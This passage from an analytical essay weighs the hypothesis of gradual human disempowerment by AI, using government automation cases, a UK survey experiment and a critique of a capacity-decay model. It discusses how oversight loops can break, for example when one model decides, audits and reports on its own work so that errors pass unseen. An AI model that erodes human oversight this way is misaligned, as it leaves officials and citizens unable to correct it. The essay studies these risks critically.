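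Outside pressure could still grow. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) point out that agencies may have to adopt AI because people outside government are using it. If applicants and fraudsters can produce thousands of plausible claims a day, an office whose staff read each one will fall behind. That situation is closer to the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

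### Who loses power, and to whom

"Loss of control" can refer to different events. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that it always depends on who holds it and at what level. The same program can give a finance ministry more control over spending and a claimant less control over whether she can pay her rent.

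| Who loses power | Who gains it | Example | Can fixed rules do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Officials and ministers | Robodebt made recipients disprove debts | Yes |
| Officials | Designers and vendors | Designers of the Dutch student grants system chose how to read the law | Yes |
| People in general | AI systems | None of the cases | Hardly |

Citizens who lose power to officials have long-established remedies, such as courts, elections and the press. These work slowly, but a person who can change the system is still in charge of it. This kind of loss doesn't require sophisticated software. Robodebt's calculations needed only division, and a government with enough clerks could have sent the same letters by hand.

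Bovens and Zouridis described officials losing power to designers, although Poland's ministry and employment services kept many of the choices. Depending on vendors carries different risks. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a supplier may go bankrupt, lose interest in a product or fail to protect it well enough against attackers, and that a system that a government depends on could be used for blackmail. The cases contain little evidence of this so far. But the Home Office's asylum tools use a model from OpenAI, so the department cannot decide alone how the model develops or how long it remains available.

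Schmitz and Bryson also argue that "ethics sinks", arrangements in which nobody can be held responsible, result from decisions about the technology and the institution and are not an inevitable effect of AI. A government can avoid them by keeping clear lines of human accountability and making sure that staff can verify that a system works. Finland did something like this when it rejected the plan to make one director general liable for every automated immigration decision. The argument is convincing but incomplete, because the people who make these design decisions often also have to save money, and accountability takes staff time.

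People in general would lose power to AI systems only if the systems determined important outcomes that nobody chose and nobody could change. Fixed rules are unlikely to do this, because somebody wrote them and somebody can usually rewrite them. But they can still leave nobody in control. Not even the IT experts could isolate the decision rules in the two old Dutch systems, though the systems themselves had gained no power. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. In their framework, control also requires a working loop in which someone observes the results, decides what to do and intervenes. In Robodebt, that loop broke because officials gave the Ombudsman false information.

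### When software can exercise judgement

Language models can now do much of the work that used to need an official, such as reading a long file, comparing contradictory statements and writing a reasoned decision. The Dutch student grants office could automate fully only after parliament had taken most of the judgement out of the law, but that step is no longer technically necessary. Rules such as Germany's section 35a and Finland's ban on machine learning used to rule out mostly things that software did badly, and now they have to prevent automation that would otherwise be feasible.

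A model that can exercise judgement can also take over the work of reviewing decisions and reporting on them. Michigan's software could accuse people of fraud, but it could not hear their appeals or audit its own work. An agency could now use language models to decide claims, answer objections, check the quality of the decisions and summarise the results for the minister. If the same model did all of this, one mistaken assumption could pass every check. The minister would then read that the system was working well, even though no human had looked at a case file.

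Officials also vary in their moral outlooks, unlike copies of one model. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that this variety keeps a bureaucracy stable, partly because some officials will question instructions or alert the public. Suppose an agency tells 200 officials to apply an unlawful rule, and each has a 2% chance of refusing publicly. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 98%. If software applies the rule and ten people supervise it, the chance falls to about 18%. One public refusal may not stop the agency from applying the rule, but without one, outsiders may never learn of the problem.

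Developers could train models to refuse unlawful instructions, and they might refuse more consistently than tired officials do. But every office that used such a model would then apply the developer's idea of what is unlawful, which would shift a lot of power from officials to the developer.

The same technology can give power back to people. A claimant can ask a language model to explain a decision and draft her objection, so appealing takes less time and skill. An agency can use a model to work out what an old program does or to switch suppliers. Whether this outweighs the new risks depends partly on who has access to good models and whether anyone has to read the objections.

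*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the gradual disempowerment hypothesis convincing mainly where AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, or where a few people gain too much power. If models reliably follow instructions, power goes to whoever gives the instructions, and the danger is the familiar one of some people gaining too much power, now with better tools. The essay allows that moderately misaligned AI could disempower people without seeking power, and treats this as worth some thought but not convincing.

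One reply is that a system can faithfully serve an institution without serving anyone in it. An asylum office might set its models the goal of clearing the backlog. Every new minister would then receive advice, forecasts and draft rules aimed at that goal, and might find it hard to pursue anything else. But human civil servants can also steer ministers this way, so the reply needs evidence that AI would make the problem much worse. None of the cases provides that evidence, because their software had no part in advising ministers or setting policy.

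### Conflict and resistance

People may also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that holds it back. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. He thinks the workers affected today may be better able to organise because many are highly skilled.

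He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger social protection, while China's government tightly controls both the technology and public debate about it. He therefore thinks a mixture of outcomes, some of them violent, is more likely than a single worldwide loss of human influence.

The cases in public administration support both objections. Lawsuits, journalists, unions and a reluctant alderman interrupted systems that would probably have continued otherwise. Results also varied by country. Finland required a general law before letting its immigration service automate, while South Africa's benefits agency continued its automated checks after losing in court because the government appealed. Amsterdam and Poland are counterexamples to the theory that each step only makes the next one easier.

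Supporters of the hypothesis have a strong reply, which is that AI could take away people's leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and protest is dangerous to a government partly because soldiers and police may side with the crowd. If AI did these jobs, strikes and protests would be weakest just when people had the most reason to use them. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help security forces prevent a revolution.

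He concedes that unrest might come only after a long period in which events followed the gradual scenario. He also concedes that a revolt could fail and strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently, and that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He accepts that people could lose control permanently even if they live peacefully with AI. His objection therefore makes a smooth decline less likely, but people could still lose control permanently after a fight.

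The British monarchy shows that a formal power can remain long after the real one has gone. The king still has to approve every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708. However, Parliament gained its position only after fighting a civil war and removing two kings, so the example also supports Jedlička's view that large transfers of power provoke open conflict.

For public agencies, the best evidence about resistance comes from a period when software could not do the jobs of the people who resisted. Judges read the files themselves, and officials in Amsterdam ran the test that ended Smart Check. Past resistance will be a better guide to the future if courts and audit offices keep people who can work independently than if they come to depend on the same few models as the agencies they review.

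### Were people in control before?

The economist Tyler Cowen raises a more basic objection in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post on Kulveit and colleagues' argument. He asks when humans were ever in control. He also expects AI to be fairly decentralised, since people can copy powerful models cheaply, and sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude against humans. He thinks lasting checks and balances are far more likely.

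The hypothesis does not require collusion. The agencies discussed here automated their work without any plan to reduce citizens' influence, and an economy could come to need people less in the same way. Decentralisation is a better objection, because many competing systems would make it harder for one company or government to dominate. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues think competition will force people to give up control, so spreading AI widely could prevent domination by a single company or government but hasten the loss of human control to AI.

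Cowen's question about the past is harder to answer. The Dutch student whose allowance depended on whether an official had seen him in a car had little control over the decision, and a fixed rule may have given him more. A fair test would compare what people could achieve before and after automation, rather than compare automation with a patient, well-informed and impartial official, as critics sometimes do. It would include how often people got what they were entitled to and whether they could correct a mistake. By that test, automation that grants clear applications quickly can increase people's control, while Robodebt plainly reduced it.

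### Feeling in control and being in control

Resistance also depends on whether people notice that they are losing influence. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people respond when they are told about this loss. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom from an online panel, matching the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read short descriptions of how the state might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions, and after each one answered questions about trust, control and whether the state should use more AI.

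The researchers randomly assigned one of five versions of each description. In the first, humans did the work. In the second, AI did it faster and, in the tax and welfare descriptions, at lower cost. The other three repeated these benefits but each added a problem: the state had become dependent on AI, people could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could understand how it reached them.

Reading only about the benefits of AI in government raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel somewhat less in control. That feeling of losing control was much stronger when the description included dependence on AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, it averaged 4.14 among people who read about human officials and 5.43 among those who read about dependence. The share above the midpoint was 45.4% in the first group and 81.6% in the second. Wuttke and colleagues also report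 45.4% as the share of the first group who wanted more AI in government, so one of these figures may be an error, but the averages also show a large increase.

The experiment shows how people react to a vivid account of dependence, but not how many would notice dependence in a real agency. In the tax version about dependence, participants read that the authority had laid off many auditors, that the remaining staff could not find the cause of systematic errors, and that a return to human checks would hardly be possible. Almost anyone would feel less in control after reading that. The human version emphasized tedious work, mistakes and slow refunds, which may explain some of the trust that people gained when they read about AI instead. Wuttke and colleagues also caution that the scenarios were hypothetical and that the participants were not a random sample of the population.

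The questions also measured a feeling. One asked whether "anonymous forces" made decisions that affected the person's life. A participant could change her answer within minutes while her influence over the British government stayed the same. People can also lose the ability to correct a mistake without having any reason to feel the loss. SyRI could produce a risk report on someone without telling her, and an asylum applicant may never learn that a caseworker read a summary that left out his main reason for fearing return.

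The feeling still matters politically, because people are unlikely to resist a loss they do not notice. Wuttke and colleagues describe a possible "failure by success", in which early efficiency wins support and people see the problems only after AI is widespread. If that is right, the strongest opposition could come after agencies have dismissed the staff needed to act on it. Telling people about these problems earlier would help, and the experiment suggests they would care. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about one of the three problems wanted the state to use less AI.

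### When a loss becomes permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a demanding standard for the final premise. Permanent disempowerment requires that humanity lose meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of restoring it. Delegation, dependence or a temporary loss of control is not enough. They also argue that each link in the chain needs its own evidence, so showing that agencies delegate a lot does not prove that people could never take the work back.

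One framework distinguishes the influence people have now from the chance that they will keep or regain it. In the Dutch student grants office, officials have almost no influence over routine awards, but parliament could change the system next year. People might be less likely to keep their influence in an office where staff still sign every decision, if that office had stopped training anyone to make those decisions.

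None of the cases comes close to this standard. In every country, a legislature, court or minister could still order a change, and four of the systems ended or moved down the scale for good. The hypothesis concerns AI that is far more capable and widespread than the software in most of these cases, so they do not refute it, but evidence for a lasting loss of control has to come from elsewhere.

A ratchet, which makes reversals rare, would not be enough to make the loss of control permanent either. Suppose people have lost influence over some part of government and have a 10% chance of winning it back each decade. The chance that they still have not succeeded after a century is only 35%, and it continues to fall. Now suppose the chance of success starts at 10% but halves every decade, because fewer people remember how to do the work and those who benefit from the new arrangement grow stronger.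 In that case, there is an 81% chance that people never regain their influence.

Whether the loss of control lasts depends on how quickly the chance of recovery shrinks. It might shrink quickly because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, people who lose economic power have less money and attention to defend their political power. The cases cannot test this, because each concerns one agency in a society where people still had jobs, votes and newspapers. The negative feedback Jedlička describes would have the opposite effect if growing anger made reversal more likely each decade.

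Sienicki and Sienicki's standard was meant to define a permanent loss of control, not to decide when governments should worry. It would be too strict for that second purpose, because nobody could prove that recovery was impossible until it was too late to prevent the loss. Governments therefore have good reason to act before there is proof. A loss that ended after thirty years would also be a disaster for the people who lived through it.

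### A simulation of lost capacity

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to show with a mathematical model how the chance of recovering human control could disappear. The paper assumes a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In this scenario, governments concentrate on visible crises and treat human deliberation as slow and expensive. Each time they bypass it, people become less able to challenge the AI's recommendations, which makes bypassing deliberation again seem more sensible.

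The central equation is

*C*(*t* + 1) = *C*(*t*) × (1 − *δD*(*t*) − *αU*(*t*)).

Here *C* is people's capacity to contest and change the AI's recommendations, and *D* is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. *U* is 1 in a year when that capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. If AI makes every decision and people's capacity goes unused, that capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in less than four years.

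With these values, Sahoo finds that governments pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With lower rates of loss it takes 40 to 50 years, and with higher rates 8 to 12. The endpoint is the same in each case, and Sahoo takes confidence from this, but the equation guarantees it. Nothing in the equation can raise *C*, so capacity can only fall or stay the same, however much a government spends on training. Because the simulation assumes that people cannot recover lost capacity, its results are not evidence that they won't.

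Suppose that each year an agency also restores a fraction *r* of the capacity it has lost, by recruiting and training people. If *ℓ* is the yearly rate of loss, capacity then settles at *r* / (*r* + *ℓ*) instead of falling to zero. With full delegation and idle staff, *ℓ* is 17%, so if *r* is 5%, capacity settles at about 23% of its original level. If the agency delegates only half its decisions and its staff keep practising, *ℓ* is 4% and capacity settles at about 56%. The 5% is invented, and a government might well choose not to pay for the recruitment and training, but that would be a political choice that a later government could change.

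The evidence behind the model is also indirect. Sahoo takes the rates of loss from research on outsourcing, privatisation, fading skills and people's ability to correct AI systems they rely on. These are reasonable sources, but they do not measure what happens to a whole government over decades. As a historical test, Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. Delegation to AGI did not cause that fall. Sahoo also describes it as a drop from 86% to 52% of total federal spending, which cannot be right, because the federal budget runs to trillions of dollars.

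The simulation is therefore best read as showing how a loss of control could become permanent if nobody rebuilt what delegation wears away. Sahoo's proposed remedies are more useful than the predicted dates. Two of them deliberately sacrifice efficiency: protected budgets for institutions that plan for the long term, and a requirement that people deliberate on the most important decisions even when AI could decide faster.

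Governments could collect the missing data on how hard it is to return an automated task to people in their own agencies. An agency that automated a task years ago could give a few hundred real cases to newly trained officials and record how long they took to decide them well and how much the training cost. If the time and cost rose sharply with each year since automation, that would support Sahoo's fear. If they stayed about the same, the loss would be expensive but repairable.
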